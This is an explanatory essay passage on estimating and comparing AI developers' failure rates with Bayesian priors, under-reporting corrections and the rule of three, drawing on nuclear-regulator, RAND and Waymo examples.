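Incidents are the failures reported so far, and exposure is the amount of use, in millions of tasks. The prior's weight, b, is also in millions of tasks, and a is the number of incidents expected under the prior over b million tasks. The prior failure rate is a ÷ b. Setting b to 5 gives the prior the same weight as a record of 5 million tasks.

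The formula is exact if incidents follow a Poisson distribution and the outsider's uncertainty about the failure rate follows a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for quantities that cannot be negative. Engineers use the formula for equipment that rarely fails. In a worked example from America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, a plant's equipment has run for 146 hours without failing. Industry data supply the prior, with a = 1.32 failures and b = 1,137 hours, or 1.16 failures per thousand hours. Adding the plant's 146 hours to b lowers the estimate to 1.32 ÷ 1,283, or 1.03 per thousand hours. The plant's record alone would give an estimate of zero, which 146 hours is too short to justify.

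For AI, suppose that the prior estimate is 0.8 failures per million tasks for a well-regarded developer and 1.2 for a poorly regarded one, and that each prior carries as much weight as data from 5 million tasks. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Well-regarded developer | Poorly regarded developer |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 6 |
| b (millions of tasks) | 5 | 5 |
| Prior rate per million tasks | 0.80 | 1.20 |
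| Estimate after 0.5 million tasks with no failures | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| Reported failures after 10 million tasks | 15 | 8 |
| Estimate after 10 million tasks | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Estimate if they report 90% and 45% of failures | 1.36 | 1.47 |

After half a million tasks without a failure, both estimates have fallen by 9%, and reputation alone still determines which is lower. The choice hardly matters for a small customer. A business that runs 100,000 tasks a year would expect about one fewer failure every 27 years from the well-regarded developer, while one that runs 100 million would expect 36 fewer every year.

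After 10 million tasks, the prior accounts for only a third of each estimate, and the poorly regarded developer has the lower estimated failure rate. Under the formula's assumptions, there is only about an 81% chance that its true failure rate is also lower.

### Correcting for unreported failures

The second comparison assumes that both developers report the same share of their failures. An outsider can correct for under-reporting by multiplying each developer's number of tasks by the share of failures it reports. If the well-regarded developer reports 90% of its failures, its 10 million tasks count as 9 million. If the poorly regarded one reports 45%, its 10 million count as 4.5 million. The estimates become 19 ÷ 14 = 1.36 and 14 ÷ 9.5 = 1.47, so the order reverses again and the poorly regarded developer has the higher estimate.

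The new order has only a 58% chance of being right. It also depends on the share of failures each developer reports, which outsiders rarely know. If the poorly regarded developer reported more than about 53% of its failures instead of 45%, it would still have the lower estimate.

Waymo makes a similar correction when it compares its cars with human drivers. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of the crashes in which human drivers injure someone, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. In its data through March 2026, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.91, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 73%. Waymo's advantage is too large for the correction to reverse, unlike the difference between the two invented developers.

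A business customer can learn something about an AI developer's reporting rate from a pilot project. Suppose the customer's staff find 20 failures, and the developer's own monitoring detected nine of them. The developer then detects about 45% of failures, and it cannot report the ones it misses. But with 20 failures the 95% confidence interval is 23% to 68%, so a pilot has to be fairly large to distinguish between developers with similar detection rates.

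Journalists can't run pilots, but they could calculate each developer's failure rate under several plausible assumptions about the share of failures that get reported. If the developers' ranking changes with the assumption, as it does here, the accurate headline is that nobody knows which developer is safer.

### Setting the prior

The value of b should reflect how uncertain the prior is. *Bayesian Inference for the Poisson Model* describes the usual approach, which is to choose the prior's mean and variance and calculate a and b from them. The value of b is the mean divided by the variance, so a vague prior, which has a large variance, has a small b.

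Suppose that developers average 1 failure per million tasks and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.7. An outsider who knew nothing else about a developer would set b to 1 ÷ 0.49, or about 2.0 million tasks. If reputation predicts failure rates as well as car makers' reputations predicted recalls, with a correlation of −0.28, it explains about 8% of the variation between developers. Knowing a developer's reputation then lowers the variance from 0.49 to 0.45 and raises b only to about 2.2 million tasks.

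The correlation also determines how far apart the priors should be. For a developer whose reputation is one standard deviation above average, the prior rate falls by 0.28 × 0.7, or about 0.2, to 0.8, and for one equally far below average it rises to 1.2. The worked example starts from these rates but gives them a weight of 5 million tasks, while the evidence from cars supports a weight of roughly 2 million.

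If developers were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.7, the prior would carry as much weight as about 27 million tasks. But reputation would matter less, because the two starting rates would be 0.94 and 1.06. With a correlation this weak, reputation can't have an effect on the estimate that is both large at the start and long-lasting.

A stronger correlation would change this. If reputation had a correlation of −0.7 with AI developers' failure rates, which nobody has shown, the starting rates would be about 0.5 and 1.5, each with the weight of about 4 million tasks. The figure of −0.28 could understate the real relation, because chance variation in recalls hides part of it, or overstate it, because the correlation almost disappeared after allowing for whether the maker was American.

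In the worked example, the reporting rates matter more than the choice of b unless b is very large. The first two columns of estimates assume that the developers report the same share of failures.

| Weight of each prior | Well-regarded, equal reporting | Poorly regarded, equal reporting | Well-regarded, 90% reported | Poorly regarded, 45% reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tasks | 1.38 | 0.87 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
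| 5 million tasks | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| 20 million tasks | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.31 |

If reporting is equal, the well-regarded developer still has the lower estimated failure rate only when b is above 17.5 million tasks. Someone who still prefers that developer after seeing its 15 failures and the other developer's 8 is giving its reputation nearly twice as much weight as its record.

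The prior should also exclude the record that the outsider will use to update it. Expert grades for AI developers partly reflect past incidents, so using both the grade and the record would count those incidents twice. A grade given before the period the record covers, or one based only on written policies, avoids most of this problem.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

For the worst failures, the number of incidents will usually be zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a rule for complications they have never seen. If a particular complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% range for its probability is about 3 ÷ n.

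The rule comes from finding the highest true probability p at which a clean record is still plausible. The chance of no events in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5% when np is about 3. A developer whose agents had completed 100 million tasks without a catastrophe could therefore still have a true rate of 3 per 100 million. At that rate, if customers ran a billion tasks a year, there would be about 30 catastrophes a year.

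The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes, and the limit misleads people who use it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this use can make comparisons incoherent. Suppose one developer's system has run 1 million tasks and another's has run 100 million, both without a catastrophe. The rule gives limits of 3 and 0.03 per million tasks, but the limits differ only because the second system has run more tasks.

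A short clean record proves little, as Waymo's record in Atlanta shows. When Waymo (2026) first included the city in its safety analysis in June, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious injury or death, which the company reports as a 100% reduction relative to human drivers. Human drivers in the same area have 0.23 such crashes per million miles, so they would have about 1.2 over that distance. Cars no safer than the average human driver would have a 29% chance of having none.

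A company's record in other cities is a much better guide to its safety in a new city than its reputation is. Waymo's record elsewhere is the reason to expect its cars to be safe in Atlanta. Across all five cities, the company reports 47 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies about three instead of 50.

### RAND's calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US death rate from crashes was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

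Proving that the cars are better takes far more driving. The last row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles needed if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

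In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) noted that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and called widespread deployment "the true test". But a company that gathers evidence this way must expose the public to the risk it is trying to measure.

Waymo had driven about 275 million miles by the end of June 2026, but at least one person had died in a crash involving its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist struck a Waymo car from behind as it entered a parking lot, landed in front of another vehicle and later died in hospital. One death raises the distance needed for the same confidence from 275 million miles to about 435 million. In its analysis of data to March 2026, Waymo said it had not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

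To show with 95% confidence that a model causes a catastrophe no more than once in a billion tasks, an AI developer would need 3 billion tasks without a catastrophe, and it might replace the model before then. Even 3 billion could be too few, because the calculation assumes that each task is an independent trial under the same conditions, but copies of a model share the same flaws. If a flaw appears only when a skilled attacker targets the model, billions of ordinary requests provide almost no evidence about it.

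### What could stand in for a clean record

Outsiders can count milder failures, which are more common. The safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) suggested this for driverless cars in reply to RAND. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes in these cars from killing people, so the crash rate is a reasonable guide to the death rate, and checking it takes only about a million miles of driving. As with workplace injuries and deaths, this helps only when the same hazards cause both mild and severe outcomes.

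Kalra and Paddock suggest simulations, faster testing under harsh conditions, tests of particular scenarios and small pilot services. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The company says the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company and covers only crashes that humans have had, while software may fail in ways that no human driver would.

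Another option is to inspect the safeguards that would stop a failure from becoming a disaster. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that self-driving cars often have a simple backup system that can stop the car safely. Engineers can verify it with conventional methods because it doesn't need machine learning. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are probably limits on which files it can change and how much money it can spend. A customer can check these limits directly, without knowing how reliable the model is.

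### Old versions and new uses

A developer's safety record covers only the versions of its system that produced the data. Zhao and colleagues note that if a test car caused a death, the redesign that followed could make the earlier data obsolete. Waymo's safety analysis combines data from every software version since its driverless service began, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Recent versions account for most of the miles, but a sudden drop in the newest version's safety could still go unnoticed for a while.

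One solution is to count only part of the old record. Suppose the well-regarded developer in the example releases a new model. Its estimated failure rate starts at 1.36 per million tasks if the old model's record still counts in full, and at the original 0.80 if that record doesn't count at all. Counting a quarter of both the old failures and the old exposure gives (4 + 3.75) ÷ (5 + 2.25), or 1.07.

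Nobody knows the right fraction. It should be higher for a small update than for a model with new training, and the outsider should choose it before looking at the record. Otherwise developers will argue that everything or nothing has changed, depending on which suits their record.

A developer's claim to have repaired a fault is a poor reason to ignore its old failures. The Machine Record (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the federal car safety regulator opened an inquiry into Waymo's repair of its school-bus fault and said that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the repair.

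New uses can make a record misleading even if the system doesn't change. For example, a model might have written marketing copy in 100 million tasks with 20 failures, and operated customers' computers in 1 million tasks with 10 failures. Its overall rate would be about 0.3 failures per million tasks, but its rate for operating computers would be 10 per million. If customers increased the computer work to 20 million tasks a year, they should expect about 200 failures a year from that work, rather than the six they would expect from the overall rate.

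Waymo's excellent record on city streets was weak evidence about two problems its cars had on freeways. The company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven relatively little. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto one near San Francisco, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Freeway construction zones led to the June 2026 recall described in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

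Buyers should therefore ask for the developer's record in their own kind of use. If that record is short, they can take the developer's record in similar uses as a prior and give it little weight.

### Proven concealment

Proof that a developer has hidden a failure should usually count for more than its good reputation. If investigators prove that the well-regarded developer concealed incidents, an outsider might lower its assumed reporting rate from 90% to 45%. In the formula, its 10 million tasks would then count as 4.5 million instead of 9 million, and its estimate would rise from 1.36 to 2.00.

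Suppose instead that the developer concealed nothing but lost its good reputation, so that its prior rate rose from 0.8 to 1.2. The estimate would rise only from 1.36 to 1.50. In this example, concealment matters more than four times as much as reputation. Concealment also makes a good reputation less credible, as at Cruise, whose reputation rested partly on figures it had reported itself.

How far to lower the reporting rate is a matter of judgment. A false statement to a regulator justifies a large reduction, while a first account that the company soon corrects may justify none. Outsiders could raise the rate again after independent auditors have searched the company's records. Few developers have let outsiders examine their records, so a developer that has never been caught hiding anything may still be doing so.

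When a developer searches for its own failures and publishes them, its reports add to the number of incidents, but they are also a reason to assume a higher reporting rate. Without that adjustment, the formula would penalise the developer for being open.

### The case for relying on reputation

The best argument for relying on reputation is that an outsider who has seen no failures has to use some prior, and supposedly neutral priors give different estimates. After 500,000 tasks without a failure, one common neutral prior gives 2 failures per million tasks, another gives 1, and the raw record gives 0. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information. It also warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

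This argument is particularly strong for frontier AI, because developers replace their models so often that outsiders only ever have a short track record for the current one. A developer's reputation is available on the day of release, and it may reflect what experts have learned about the company's staff and methods.

Zhao and colleagues show how much prior knowledge can change the amount of road testing needed. Suppose that before any road tests, engineers are 90% confident that their cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Under a method that otherwise assumes the worst, they need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans. If they start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million miles.

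But the 90% confidence has to come from evidence such as simulations or a verified backup system. A good reputation is much weaker evidence, and treating it as equivalent would mean skipping about 200 million miles of testing without adequate grounds. Zhao and colleagues warn that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and unjustified assumptions "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

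Using all the available information also means using better evidence than reputation where it exists. The NRC based its prior on how equipment performed across the industry. An outsider judging an AI developer can start from the average failure rate for similar products, factor in the record of the developer's previous model at reduced weight, and then adjust slightly for reputation. If buyers gave reputation more weight than this, developers would have more reason to spend money on publicity and less reason to spend it on preventing failures.

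Reputation is therefore a sensible way to choose between developers when little is at stake and nothing else distinguishes them, but it is not a good enough reason to let a model do something that could cause a catastrophe.

### What to ask a developer for

Exposure, meaning how much a system is used, comes first because nobody can calculate a failure rate without it, and the laws on reporting AI incidents do not appear to require anyone to report it.

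1. Ask how many tasks the system has done, broken down by version and type of use. If the developer won't give exact numbers, ask for a range.
2. Ask for the number of failures in the same period and uses, including near misses, and for the definition of a failure.
3. Ask how the developer finds failures and what share it thinks it misses. Compare the answer with your own pilot.
4. Ask what has changed since the period the figures cover, and whether any fault has come back after a repair.
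5. For failures too rare to count, ask for independent test results and for the limits on what the system can do when it goes wrong.
6. Ask who outside the company has checked these answers, whether they were free to publish what they found, and whether any regulator has penalised the company for a false or incomplete report.
7. Use the developer's reputation to fill the gaps that remain, with a weight of a few million tasks at most if failures are about as common as in the worked example.
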